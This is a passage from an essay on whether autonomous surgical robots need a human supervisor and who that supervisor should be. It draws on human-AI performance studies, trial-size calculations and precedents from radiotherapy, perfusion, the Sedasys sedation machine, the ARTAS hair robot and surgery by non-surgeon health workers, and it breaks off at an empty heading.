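Battaglia, Boehm and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Autonomous Surgery*, argue that research should help surgeons perform better instead of replacing them. They want robots that can sense what the surgeon intends, how skilled the surgeon is and how hard the surgeon has to concentrate, and that adjust their help accordingly. They expect a surgeon working with such a robot to be more effective than a robot working alone.

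Researchers have tested similar predictions many times outside surgery. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. It reports differences in performance as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

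People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

In one set of experiments included in the analysis, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was still worse than the AI alone. On the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

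If surgery works the same way, a supervisor will help as long as surgeons are better than the robot, but may do harm once the robot is clearly better. The supervisor could do this by rejecting correct cuts, as surgeons did with nearly a quarter of them in the mock-overlay experiment.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis with 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which it had included, and found the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments did not test the AI by itself. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage.

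There are good reasons not to apply these numbers directly to operating rooms. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave advice and a person then made the final decision, whereas a supervisor lets the robot act and intervenes occasionally. The experiments also mostly measured average performance, but a supervisor is there to prevent rare disasters. A supervisor who made the stitches slightly worse on average but saved one patient in a thousand from bleeding to death would look like a failure in most of these experiments.

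The findings also suggest a way to keep a human supervisor. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though the researchers warn that this doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. If supervisors do harm by interfering with good stitches, a hospital could leave the stitching to a robot that is better at it and still have a person approve the plan and treat complications.

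### How many operations a trial would need

The lack of clinical proof is probably the best reason to require a supervisor today. Battaglia and colleagues searched the literature on robotic keyhole surgery in March 2021 and found no studies of how full or partial autonomy affects patients. Trials have compared Robodoc and AquaBeam with surgery by hand, but a surgeon was in charge throughout. Yip and Das call randomized trials necessary and note that surgeons have used them to reject techniques that had looked promising.

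Opponents of the requirement can point out that nobody has proved that supervisors help, either. But removing a useful supervisor too early is the more worrying mistake because patients could die, whereas keeping a useless one wastes money and may cause some needless stops during surgery.

How much evidence would be enough? Suppose a robot completes *n* operations without a serious error. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the error rate:

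*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n*, this is very close to 3/*n*.

| Operations without a serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

SRT-H's eight successes are thus compatible with a serious error in almost a third of operations. Most published estimates suggest that surgeons injure the main bile duct, the worst common mistake in gallbladder removal, in about 0.2% to 0.5% of keyhole operations. If we take 0.3% as a middle figure, the robot's error rate could be a hundred times as high as the surgeons' and still be compatible with eight clean operations. The upper limit of almost a third also applies only to cases like those in the test, which used organs from dead pigs.

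If a robot completed 1,000 operations without an injury, the upper bound on its injury rate would fall to 0.3%. But a robot exactly as safe as the surgeons would have only about a 5% chance of doing this. To have an 80% chance, it would need an injury rate about one-thirteenth of theirs.

A fairer trial has to allow some injuries. A hospital group could rule out an injury rate of 0.6%, twice the surgeons' rate, if about 3,250 robotic operations led to no more than 12 injuries. A robot as safe as the surgeons would pass this test roughly four times out of five. A randomized comparison with the same aim would need about 4,100 patients in each group. Trials of this size are feasible for an operation as common as gallbladder removal but would be hard to run for rarer ones.

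The supervisor's presence would also make trials hard to interpret. Hospitals would surely run the first trials with a supervisor present, so 1,000 operations without harm to a patient would show that the robot and the supervisor are safe together. To assess the robot alone, researchers would have to record every intervention and ask independent surgeons what would have happened without it. If supervisors had stopped the robot from cutting the wrong duct in five of the 1,000 operations, the robot alone would have caused that injury about 0.5% of the time, even though no patient was harmed in the trial.

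A trial comparing the robot with and without a supervisor would directly test whether supervision prevents injuries, but it would have to be very large. If the robot alone injures 0.3% of patients and a supervisor prevents 40% of those injuries, the trial would need about 26,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Reviewing recorded interventions is less rigorous but much more practical.

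Even a large trial provides little evidence about a robot's safety in patients with rare anatomy. If a variation occurs in one patient in 200, a trial of 1,000 patients will include about five people who have it. Even if all five operations go well, the failure rate for such patients could be as high as 45% (the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound). There could therefore be enough evidence to let a robot operate unsupervised on patients whose preoperative scans show ordinary anatomy long before there is enough for patients with rare variations.

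### Where no supervisor is available

Some patients can't get a surgeon, even if they can pay for one. Agler's slides suggest that AI-guided devices and remote surgery could extend specialist care to remote places and to forward operating bases, the military outposts nearest the fighting. The slides list the FDA's work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on robotic devices, and with the Office of Naval Research on automated and autonomous critical care.

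Most surgical robot projects for places without a surgeon on site have had a surgeon control the robot remotely. DARPA's Trauma Pod, a 2000s project, was meant to treat wounded soldiers with no surgeon beside them, but Yip and Das class it as direct control because a surgeon steered the instruments. In February 2024, surgeons in Nebraska steered a small robot aboard the International Space Station to cut rubber bands that stood in for tissue. ARPA-H, a US agency that funds ambitious medical research, has gone further with its Autonomous Interventions and Robotics program. One aim is to automate the removal of blood clots that cause strokes, a treatment that many hospitals have no specialist to provide.

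Remote control or supervision fails when the signal is slow or absent. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are, and the reply takes just as long. An astronaut with a torn artery could bleed to death before a surgeon on Earth saw the injury. A submarine may have to maintain radio silence, and an enemy can jam a battlefield connection.

Even in these places, a crewmate or medic is usually there to position the patient, give the anesthetic and load the robot's clips, and could also press a stop button. Requiring a surgeon to supervise would often prevent such an operation, but requiring only that someone supervise rarely would. The exceptions are when everyone else is injured or the only medic has several patients at once.

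For those cases, the better comparison is with no operation. Suppose a wounded soldier has a 50% chance of dying without surgery, and a robot working alone would save the soldier unless it made a fatal error. The robot is worth using if it makes such errors less than half the time. Fourteen successful operations in a row would be enough to rule out an error rate above 20%, while routine gallbladder removal would require a thousand or more successful operations.

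Khanna and colleagues want developers to show that an autonomous robot meets a clinical need before they build it. Treating patients whom no surgeon can reach is an obvious example. But those 14 operations would have to be on similar injuries. Autonomous robots cannot yet treat a soldier bleeding from a torn vessel, so dropping the requirement for a human supervisor would not help that soldier now.

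## Workers who run treatment machines under a doctor's orders

For some treatments, a doctor gives the order but someone with shorter or different training often attends the machine. Radiation therapists deliver beams strong enough to kill a patient, and perfusionists run the machines that keep patients alive while their hearts are stopped. Nurses have run a machine that sedates patients, and technicians work beside a robot that harvests hair for transplants.

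### Radiotherapy and the CyberKnife

The CyberKnife is a small radiation source on an industrial robot arm. It sends many thin beams into a tumor from different directions, and the dose adds up where they cross. During the session it takes X-rays, moves the arm to follow the tumor, and pauses if the tumor shifts too far. This treatment is called radiosurgery. Gumbs and colleagues group it with bone milling because in both, the clinician supervises the destruction of tissue instead of performing it.

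A radiation oncologist outlines the tumor on a scan, prescribes the dose and sets limits for nearby organs. For a target in the brain, a neurosurgeon usually shares this work. A planner then calculates the beams, the oncologist approves the result, and a medical physicist checks the calculation and the machine. A radiation therapist positions the patient, leaves the shielded room, starts the beam and watches on a camera and a control screen. The therapist can stop the beam at any time without asking a doctor. In brain radiosurgery, a surgeon may approve the plan while a therapist runs the machine.

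American radiation therapists usually have a two-year or four-year degree and pass a national examination. Most states license them. Medical physicists have a graduate degree and a residency, and hospitals rely mainly on board certification because few states license them.

Accidents did much to shape these checks. Between 1985 and 1987, a computer-controlled machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and several of them died. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the events in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). In Tyler, Texas, an operator corrected a typing mistake so quickly that the software left the machine set up incorrectly. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54," which was no use to the operator. Harmless stops were common, so the operator pressed a key to proceed. The camera was off and the intercom did not work, so the operator did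 not know that the first dose had hurt the patient, and the second hit him as he was trying to get up.

That operator had full authority to stop the treatment but lacked the information to know when to do so. The manufacturer had also relied on software for safeguards that were separate hardware in an older model. It later added an independent circuit to cut off the beam and made operators re-enter every setting after a dose-related stop.

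In other accidents, the machine did what its settings required. Walt Bogdanich described one in the New York Times article *Radiation Offers New Cures, and Ways to Do Harm* (2010). At a New York hospital in 2005, a computer crashed while staff were saving a patient's revised treatment plan, and the file lost its instructions for the metal leaves that shape the beam. Therapists treated the patient three times with the leaves wide open. A physicist did not run the test that revealed the mistake until after the third session. The patient died in 2007. At a hospital in Springfield, Missouri, a physicist calibrated a radiosurgery machine with a probe of the wrong size. Staff could not have caught that error by watching the control screen, and they gave 76 patients about 50% too much radiation over five years.

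The World Health Organization's *Radiotherapy Risk Profile* (2008) collected reports of 3,125 patients harmed by radiotherapy errors between 1976 and 2007, 38 of whom died. Most of these patients were harmed by errors made before a therapist switched on the beam. Errors in planning accounted for 55% of the patients and errors in bringing new equipment into use for another 25%, while errors in delivery accounted for only about 10%. These are shares of patients, and one planning error can harm dozens of them, so the figures overstate how often planning goes wrong. Hospitals also fail to report many errors.

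The best argument for separating plan approval from delivery is that a different person checks the plan before anyone acts on it, and the physicist's check does not depend on the attention of the oncologist or the therapist. But information can be lost or garbled as it passes between people, which accounted for about 9% of the patients in the World Health Organization's figures. If a surgeon approved a robot's plan and then left someone else to supervise, the hospital would need a way to confirm that the robot had loaded that plan.

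### When the doctor has to be there

American rules on whether a doctor must be present come largely from the payment conditions of Medicare, the federal insurance program. Since 2020, Medicare has generally let hospitals deliver outpatient treatment under a doctor's overall direction, without requiring the doctor to be present. Radiotherapy centers outside hospitals need direct supervision, which used to mean that a doctor had to be close by and immediately available. Since January 2026, the doctor can supervise by live video, though not by telephone alone, according to The ASCO Post's *Significant Medicare Physician Reimbursement Methodology Changes Finalized for 2026*. Vision RT's *2026 MPFS Final Rule* (2025), a presentation hosted by a company that sells patient-positioning cameras, confirms that the change applies to delivering radiation.

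Doctors can conduct the regular visit during ordinary radiotherapy by video, but Vision RT lists radiosurgery among the treatments that still need a visit in person. A good reason for the difference, whether or not Medicare had it in mind, is that a dose error is more serious when the treatment has fewer sessions. If one session out of 30 is 50% too strong, the patient's total dose rises by less than 2%, and staff can reduce the later sessions to compensate. The same error in a single-session treatment gives the patient 50% too much radiation, with no later sessions to reduce.

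Medicare is stricter about surgery. The American College of Radiology's *2026 MPFS Final Rule Preliminary Summary* reports that video supervision is not allowed for services whose payment includes 10 or 90 days of follow-up care, which includes most operations. Where video is allowed, Medicare still expects the doctor to judge case by case whether it is appropriate.

### How perfusionists became a profession

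A heart-lung machine takes blood from the patient, adds oxygen and pumps it back, so surgeons can operate on a stopped heart. John Gibbon first operated successfully with one in 1953, and surgeons in Brazil followed in 1956, according to *The SBCCV/SBCEC Standards and Guidelines for Perfusion Practice* (Liguori, 2019).

When the heart-lung machine was new, nobody had trained to run it. The first perfusionists, as its operators are called, were surgeons and other physicians in Brazil, according to *The Brazilian Society for Cardiovascular Surgery (SBCCV) and Brazilian Society for Extracorporeal*. American hospitals also used laboratory technicians, nurses and others who had helped with the experiments. In the 1960s Americans learned the work by apprenticeship, as many people in poorer countries still do, according to *Pediatric Cardiac Service Development Programs for Low- and Middle-Income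 Countries*.

American perfusionists founded a society in 1964 and held their first certification examination in 1972. In *Classic literature and textbooks in perfusion, how they continue to influence*, Sistino (2023) remembers studying in 1974 from a textbook that treated perfusion as an "emerging profession." The American Board of Cardiovascular Perfusion took over certification in 1975, and the American Medical Association recognized the occupation the next year. Texas passed a licensing law in 1993, forty years after Gibbon's operation, and some states still have no such law.

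Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Normothermic regional perfusion and ex vivo perfusion position* that perfusionists now need formal education, clinical rotations and an examination to be certified. To stay certified, they must also keep running the machine, normally for at least 40 cases a year. Shackelford (2025) reports in *Finding "Time" for recertification* that the board changed its rules on counting cases in the mid-1990s, when surgeons began doing more heart operations without the machine, and that it recently began to give credit for realistic simulation. Surgeons who supervised robots could similarly be required to keep operating by hand.

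Other places have moved more slowly. A European board has certified perfusionists since 1991, according to *The European Board of Cardiovascular Perfusion statement on organ perfusion* (Debeuckelaere, Bauer and colleagues, 2025). But *Evaluation of university and training standards in clinical perfusion, an European-wide survey* finds that training still differs between countries. In Brazil, biologists, nurses, pharmacists and members of two other professions can specialize in perfusion, but there is no standard curriculum.

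During an operation, the surgeon and the anesthesiologist decide what the patient needs, and the perfusionist prepares and runs the heart-lung machine and watches pressures, oxygen and clotting. The European survey describes this as work on a physician's order. *Between Air and Artery*, a history of heart-lung machines, describes the modern perfusionist as a clinical decision-maker. Both descriptions fit, because a doctor orders the treatment but the perfusionist often cannot wait for instructions. The perfusionist has to stop the pump and clamp the line within seconds if air gets into the tubing, and turn the pump by hand if the power fails.

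*A retrospective study on perfusion incidents and safety devices* (Mejak, Stammers and colleagues, 2000) surveyed American perfusionists, who run heart-lung machines, about two years of operations. Respondents reported an incident in about one operation in 138, and a serious injury or death in about one in 1,450. The survey relied on their own reports and is more than 25 years old. It also did not compare perfusionists with doctors running the machines, so it cannot show whether patients were better or worse off after perfusionists took over the work.

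Perfusion is the best precedent for a new profession that handles sudden emergencies, because the perfusionist takes over rather than a doctor. It is a weaker precedent for monitoring. Perfusionists adjust the machine throughout the operation, which keeps them attentive and skilled, whereas the supervisor of a reliable robot would mostly wait. The surgeon also stays in the room throughout. The profession developed only after the machine was in use, so the first people to supervise autonomous robots may well be surgeons, even if a separate profession later replaces them in that role.

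### How Sedasys worked

Sedasys came much closer to the proposal for surgical robots. It was a machine for sedating people during a colonoscopy or a similar camera examination of the stomach and gullet. It used propofol, a drug that works and wears off quickly but can stop a patient's breathing. The drug's American label reserves it for people trained in general anesthesia, but Sedasys let a nurse give it on the orders of the gastroenterologist doing the examination.

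The doctor chose a dose rate, and the machine calculated the first dose from the patient's weight and delivered it over three minutes. It measured breathing, oxygen, heart rate and blood pressure. Every few minutes, a recorded voice and a vibrating handset prompted the patient to squeeze the handset, and the machine blocked any increase in the dose rate if the patient responded slowly. At an early sign of trouble, the machine paused the drug and resumed at a lower rate. If breathing stopped or oxygen fell too far, it stopped the drug until someone restarted it by hand.

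Lin, La Selva and colleagues (2017) point out in *One year experience with computer-assisted propofol sedation for colonoscopy* that the machine could never raise the dose on its own. It acted independently only to lighten sedation or give more oxygen. Designers could likewise let a surgical robot pause or retreat by itself but not cut. That would make the robot safer but remove most of the reason for having it.

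### What the trial found and why the FDA first refused

Ethicon Endo-Surgery, a Johnson & Johnson company, tested Sedasys, a machine that sedates patients with propofol, in a 2007 trial of 1,000 patients at eight American centers. The trial randomly assigned patients to the machine or to the usual sedatives, which a nurse gave by hand. None of the nurses had trained in general anesthesia. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2013) gives the main results.

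| Outcome | Sedasys | Usual sedation |
|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen during colonoscopy | 5% (18 of 358) | 15% (56 of 363) |
| Low oxygen during stomach examination | 12% (17 of 138) | 17% (24 of 141) |
| Average recovery time after colonoscopy | 2.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Deeper sedation than intended, all patients | 2.4% (12 of 496) | 1.0% (5 of 504) |

No patient in the Sedasys group had a serious complication. But the trial compared propofol from the machine with different drugs, not with propofol from an anesthesiologist, so it could not show that a nurse with the machine was as safe as the specialist the machine would replace. The company paid for the trial, and staff knew which treatment each patient was getting, as NEJM Clinician notes. In most of the colonoscopies, staff also gave at least one extra dose by pressing a button, so the results depended on staff as well as the machine.

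In 2009, an FDA advisory panel voted 8 to 2 in favor of approving the machine with conditions. The agency refused approval in 2010, but announced in FDA (2011) that another committee would review the refusal. Its objections concerned the people who would run the machine more than the machine itself. Some patients had become more deeply sedated than intended, and the FDA doubted that staff without anesthesia training could handle that. The company had proposed to train them, but had not tested whether the training worked on real patients.

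Chance could explain the difference between twelve cases and five. The FDA's caution was still reasonable, because a patient in deep sedation may stop breathing. The FDA needed to know whether the nurse could rescue that patient, and the trial could not show this because no such emergency became serious.

### The conditions for approval

The FDA approved Sedasys in May 2013 for healthy adults and those with only mild disease. One team member had to watch the patient and manage the sedation, and could take no part in the examination. The panel had voted 10 to 0 for such a dedicated person, with at least a nurse's training. That person also had to complete an approved course of online teaching and five simulated emergencies. An anesthesia professional had to be on site and immediately available.

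The FDA also described two studies the company could use to get the last condition removed. In the first, with 866 patients, a single confirmed failure to respond to an alarm would keep the requirement for an anesthesia professional. The second would follow 7,430 patients and count how often an anesthesia professional had to rescue a patient's breathing. Two rescues would keep the condition, as would one caused by poor training. If the true rate were one rescue in 1,000 patients, the chance of seeing no more than one in the second study would be about 0.5%.

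This rule is much more useful than a general demand for a specialist because it specifies what the specialist is there to do and what evidence would make the specialist unnecessary. A regulator could write a similar rule for a surgeon on standby.

Lin and colleagues, at Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle, reported on 2,677 colonoscopies with Sedasys. A specially trained nurse ran the machine, a technician helped the gastroenterologist, and an anesthesia professional was somewhere in the building. Twenty patients had mildly low oxygen, which the team treated by lifting the chin and reducing or pausing the drug. Two needed a mask for less than a minute to help them breathe. The gastroenterologist called an anesthesiologist for one of them, who recovered before the anesthesiologist had to do anything.

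Anesthesiologists rescued none of the 2,677 patients, so the true rate of such rescues is probably below about one in 900. These were low-risk patients, and five of the paper's 14 authors had consulted for Sedasys. Even so, the nurses and gastroenterologists handled the common problems themselves, something the FDA had doubted they could do.

### Opposition and withdrawal

Anesthesiologists lobbied against Sedasys for years, according to the Americus Times-Recorder's *Sedation device could replace doctors* (2015). The American Society of Anesthesiologists supported the FDA's refusal to approve the machine. *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports the society's objections: there was too little safety data, the machine was limited in what it could measure, and it could not prevent or manage a loss of consciousness.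 Once approval looked likely, the society pushed for restrictive guidelines instead. It published guidelines in 2014 without endorsing the machine, according to HealthLeaders.

They had money at stake, since anesthesia for colonoscopies cost Americans an estimated $1.1 billion in 2009. That does not make their objections wrong, and the FDA shared the main one. Surgeons would have a similar interest in who may supervise a robot, so regulators should ask both surgeons and the robot's manufacturer for evidence.

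Ethicon withdrew Sedasys in March 2016, after only a few hospitals had used it. In AORN's *The Sinking of Sedasys* (2024), the company says it wanted to focus on faster-growing products and denies that safety was a reason. Sales were reportedly lower than expected. The approval excluded sicker patients, and hospitals were unsure how close "immediately available" had to be. Some may also have feared lawsuits.

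The way insurers paid for colonoscopies was probably the biggest obstacle to Sedasys. It cost $150 to $200 per patient, compared with $600 to $2,000 for an anesthesia professional. But the clinic had to pay for Sedasys out of its fixed fee, while the anesthesia professional billed the insurer separately, so the clinic lost money by choosing the cheaper option. *Developments in procedural sedation for adults* reports that anesthesia staff took part in 16.7% of American outpatient colonoscopies in 2006 and 58.1% in 2015, so their use was growing while the machine that might have replaced them was on sale. A new supervisory profession could fail for the same reason, however safe it was, if hospitals could bill separately for a surgeon but not for the new supervisor.

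*Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics* lists Sedasys among failed innovations. The product failed, but its division of labor continued at Virginia Mason, where nurses went on giving propofol with ordinary hospital pumps under the same dose limits. Lin, La Selva and colleagues (2021), in *Nurse-Administered Propofol Continuous Infusion Sedation*, found that four of 3,331 patients briefly needed a mask, compared with eight of 3,603 with Sedasys, and found no serious complications from the sedation. The comparison is with earlier patients at one hospital, but it suggests that the trained nurse and the dosing rules had contributed more to safety than the machine's automatic controls.

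### The hair transplant robot

The ARTAS robot takes hair follicles from the back of the head for transplant to a bald area. Lee and colleagues describe how its software tracks each follicle, adjusts for head movements and lines up the tool at the best angle. The robot then cuts a small circle around the follicle. A doctor decides whether the patient is suitable, marks the area and reviews the plan. Whoever attends the robot can pause it.

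Technicians traditionally do much of the remaining work. They lift out the loosened follicles with forceps, sort them under a microscope and often place them in incisions that the doctor has made. Many learned on the job and have no clinical license. The dispute is about how much more they may do. The International Society of Hair Restoration Surgery holds that only a doctor, or another licensed clinician acting within the law, should harvest follicles or make the incisions. It has campaigned against clinics where unlicensed technicians do nearly the whole operation and a doctor is in charge in name only.

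That campaign is mostly about hand-held tools, not ARTAS. The robot makes it harder to say who is harvesting. A technician who starts the robot and watches it cut has not held the blade, but may be the only person in the room who could notice a problem. A clinic could call this assisting, and the society could call it surgery. The four jobs of a supervisor make the disagreement clearer, because this technician does the monitoring and would also have to begin any takeover.

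*Robotic Follicular Unit Extraction in Hair Transplantation* (Avram and Watkins, 2014) reports that the robot cut through an average of 6.6% of follicles, though the rate varied widely between patients. The patient loses only a few hairs with each damaged follicle, and a session involves a thousand or more follicles, so an attendant can notice repeated damage and change the settings before the loss is significant. Scarring, infection and a reaction to the local anesthetic are the more serious risks. There is little evidence on whether patients do worse when a technician attends the robot instead of a doctor.

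### What would carry over to soft tissue

In all four treatments, a doctor decides what the patient needs, and the person running the machine can stop or adjust it without waiting for permission. What happens after a stop differs greatly from one treatment to another.

| Machine | Person at the machine | What happens if it stops | How fast harm develops |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberKnife | Radiation therapist | Staff can resume later | Days to years, and it is usually permanent |
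| Heart-lung machine | Perfusionist | The brain runs short of oxygen | Seconds to minutes |
| Sedasys | Nurse | The patient wakes up | Minutes |
| ARTAS | Doctor or technician | Staff can resume later | Mostly days to months |

The heart-lung machine is the only machine in this section that nobody can safely switch off and leave, and its operators need their own profession. A nurse could learn to use the Sedasys sedation machine in a short course because switching it off solved most problems. How much training a robot's supervisor needs may therefore depend less on how autonomous the robot is than on the patient's condition when it stops.

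The targets are also more predictable than soft tissue. A tumor in the skull stays where it was on the scan, and one in the lung moves with each breath in a pattern that the CyberKnife can follow. Follicles are in plain view. A patient's condition can change quickly under Sedasys or on a heart-lung machine, but most of the changes appear as numbers with known safe limits. During a gallbladder removal, the robot's cuts change the shape of the tissue, and the bile duct may be hidden under fat or scar tissue. The supervisor can't rely on a number on a screen to recognize that the robot has taken hold of the wrong tube. Radiation therapists and perfusionists do skilled work, but their record is not evidence that someone without surgical training could recognize that mistake.

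Who should supervise a surgical robot depends on how quickly its errors cause harm. A cut bile duct resembles a radiation overdose, because the patient may not fall ill for days and stopping the robot afterwards does not undo the injury. Radiotherapy's independent checks support having someone verify the anatomy before the robot cuts, and that person would not need to be able to operate. A torn artery is more like air in a heart-lung machine, because someone must act within seconds. But a perfusionist clamps a plastic tube outside the body, in full view, while clamping an artery deep in the abdomen requires someone who can operate.

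These precedents are therefore most useful for robots that work on bone, because the bone stays still and most failures leave time to call for help. A hospital could start with the FDA's approach to Sedasys, giving a trained supervisor no other task and keeping a surgeon on site. It would decide in advance how few interventions by the surgeon would justify letting the surgeon move further away, then record every time the surgeon had to step in.

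## Surgery by health workers who are not surgeons

The main practical argument for a supervisory profession is that the world has too few surgeons. A robot that needs a surgeon in the room would not help a hospital that has none, but if the robot supplied the surgical skill, the hospital could offer operations with a supervisor who took less time to train. No hospital has tried using such a supervisor with an autonomous robot. However, health workers who are not surgeons already operate by hand in many countries, and their results give some idea of how much training an operation requires.

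### How many surgeons are missing

Nepogodiev, Picciochi and colleagues (2025), in *Surgical health policy 2025–35*, estimate that people go without at least 160 million operations they need each year, up from 143 million in a 2015 estimate. The new figure assumes that every country needs 5,000 operations a year per 100,000 people, so it measures the shortfall from a target rather than counting patients. *Systematic review of the Lancet Commission on Global Surgery indicators* (2026) found that most studies that model such national figures do not explain their data or methods well. Even so, the shortage is clearly enormous. Nepogodiev and colleagues estimate a shortage of more than a million surgeons and anesthetists, and surgical training takes at least four years.

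Barnabas Alayande, a surgeon who teaches in Rwanda, says that training 2,500 surgeons since 2015 has raised their number by only 0.06 per 100,000 people. He told Africa Solutions Media Hub (*Commitment to change*, 2025) that training enough surgeons could take 300 years at that pace.

Rich countries have a milder shortage of surgeons. The Association of American Medical Colleges projected in 2024 that the United States would be short 10,100 to 19,900 surgeons by 2036. Axel Krieger, whose group built the gallbladder robot SRT-H, expects demand to rise much faster, with the number of cases more than doubling in ten years. He suggests in Becker's ASC's *Surgery's future gold standard* that autonomous robots could relieve the shortage while doctors advise and take over if necessary. That would save surgeons' time only if one surgeon could supervise several robots or someone else supervised them.

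Pierre Dupont expects robots to spread advanced procedures without a new profession. In his 2025 interview with the Harvard Gazette, he describes clinicians who may do a particular procedure only ten times a year. A robot that learns could act like an experienced colleague, explaining its next step or asking whether to place a device a little to the left. Dupont's laboratory works on repairing heart valves through a catheter, a skill that doctors need frequent practice to learn and keep. He thinks a learning robot could make the repair safe in community hospitals that see few such patients.

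Dupont's robot would raise the skill of a clinician who already does the procedure. It could help a small American hospital that has a cardiologist, but a district hospital with no specialist would still have nobody to use it.

### Hernia repair in Sierra Leone

*Outcomes After Elective Inguinal Hernia Repair Performed by Associate Clinicians* (Thomas Ashley, Hannah Ashley and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomized trial of task-sharing, which means training non-specialist health workers to do specialists' work. The researchers assigned 230 men in Sierra Leone to have a groin hernia repaired by a medical doctor or by an associate clinician, whose education falls between a nurse's and a doctor's. The associate clinicians had a three-year diploma in community health, at least two years' work experience and three years of surgical training. The doctors had finished medical school and an internship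 but had not specialized in surgery.

Both groups already repaired hernias with stitches. Their training in mesh repair consisted of one day of theory and one to three days of supervised operating. Senior surgeons then graded the 13 trainees, and 11 passed. *Outcomes after elective inguinal hernia repair with mesh performed by associate clinicians* (Ashley, Ashley and colleagues, 2025) followed the patients for five years.

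| Outcome | Associate clinicians | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Any complication after two weeks | 29.6% | 29.8% |
| Hernia returned within one year | 0.9% (1 of 109) | 6.9% (7 of 102) |
| Hernia returned within five years | 1.7% (2 of 115) | 7.0% (8 of 114) |
| Died of any cause within five years | 12.2% | 8.8% |

The researchers did not attribute any of the deaths to the surgery. The associate clinicians did at least as well as the doctors, but the trial is weak evidence that they did better. According to *Assessing the impact of anaesthetic and surgical task-shifting globally*, only six associate clinicians and five doctors did all the operations, so one or two poor operators could account for most of the difference. In a similar study in Ghana, hernias returned in 0.9% of patients treated by doctors and 2.8% of those treated by specialist surgeons.

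The patients were also easy to operate on. They were fairly healthy men whose hernias could be pushed back in, and nearly all needed only local anesthetic. More than half of the 918 people screened for the training and the trial did not qualify. An associate clinician's good results therefore depend partly on someone choosing suitable patients. For a robot, that choice would be part of plan approval.

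### Cesarean sections

A cesarean section is a harder test because it is often an emergency and the mother can bleed heavily. Mozambique has trained assistant medical officers to operate since the 1980s, in a three-year course that includes a one-year internship. *A comparative study of caesarean deliveries by assistant medical officers and obstetricians in Mozambique* (Pereira et al., 1996) compared 958 cesareans by these officers with 1,113 by obstetricians. The only clear difference was that wounds separated slightly more often after the officers' operations. A later study by Pereira's group found that nearly nine in ten of the officers were still working in district hospitals seven years after qualifying, while none of the doctors were. A profession whose qualifications are harder to use elsewhere may therefore help rural patients, even if training its members saves little time.

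Ethiopia has used much shorter training. *Reducing Maternal Deaths in Ethiopia* reports that health officers, who have a bachelor's degree, learned obstetric surgery in four months and then performed 169 of 207 consecutive obstetric operations at four rural institutions. General practitioners performed the rest.

*Postoperative outcome of caesarean sections and other major emergency obstetric surgery* compared clinical officers in Malawi, who are not doctors, with doctors (medical officers). Among the clinical officers' patients, 22 of 1,875 women (1.2%) died, compared with 1 of 256 (0.4%) among the doctors' patients. The difference was not statistically significant, but this does not show that the two groups were equally safe. Because only one of the doctors' patients died, the figures are compatible with a death rate for clinical officers' patients anywhere from less than half to about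 twenty times the rate for doctors' patients.

Wilson, Lilford and Coomarasamy (2011) combined six such studies, covering about 16,000 women, in *A comparison of clinical officers with medical doctors on outcomes of caesarean section in the developing world*. The odds of the mother's death were 46% higher with clinical officers, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 22% lower to 175% higher. The differences in wound problems were clearer, with the odds of infection 58% higher and the odds of the wound reopening 89% higher. A robot that stitched well might make reopening less common.

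None of the six studies randomly assigned women to an operator, and combining the studies does not remove the differences between the operators' patients. *A cost-effectiveness study of caesarean-section deliveries* reports large differences in Burkina Faso, where 53% of the obstetricians' cesareans took place in national hospitals, compared with none of the clinical officers'. Obstructed labor was more common among the clinical officers' patients (53% compared with 39%), while more of the obstetricians' patients had come from another facility (85% compared with 71%). Newborns died about twice as often after clinical officers' operations as after obstetricians', but some of those babies were probably in danger before the operation.

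Confounding can also make the less-trained workers look better. In *Caesarean section performed by medical doctors and associate clinicians in Sierra Leone* (2019), van Duinen and colleagues followed 1,274 operations. One of the associate clinicians' 443 patients died, compared with 15 of the doctors' 831. The doctors' death rate was about eight times as high, but this isn't a fair comparison of safety, because the doctors did more of their operations outside office hours, when patients may have been sicker and hospitals had fewer staff.

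Nepogodiev and colleagues say that surgery by health workers who are not surgeons appears safe for selected patients having cesareans or hernia repairs, but that nobody has established its limits or the best way to supervise these workers. *Bridging the human resource gap in surgical and anesthesia care* describes two Cochrane reviews (assessments of all the available studies on a question) of non-specialists who gave anesthesia or performed abortions. Neither review found enough good evidence to determine whether specialists were safer.

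### Optometrists and eye lasers

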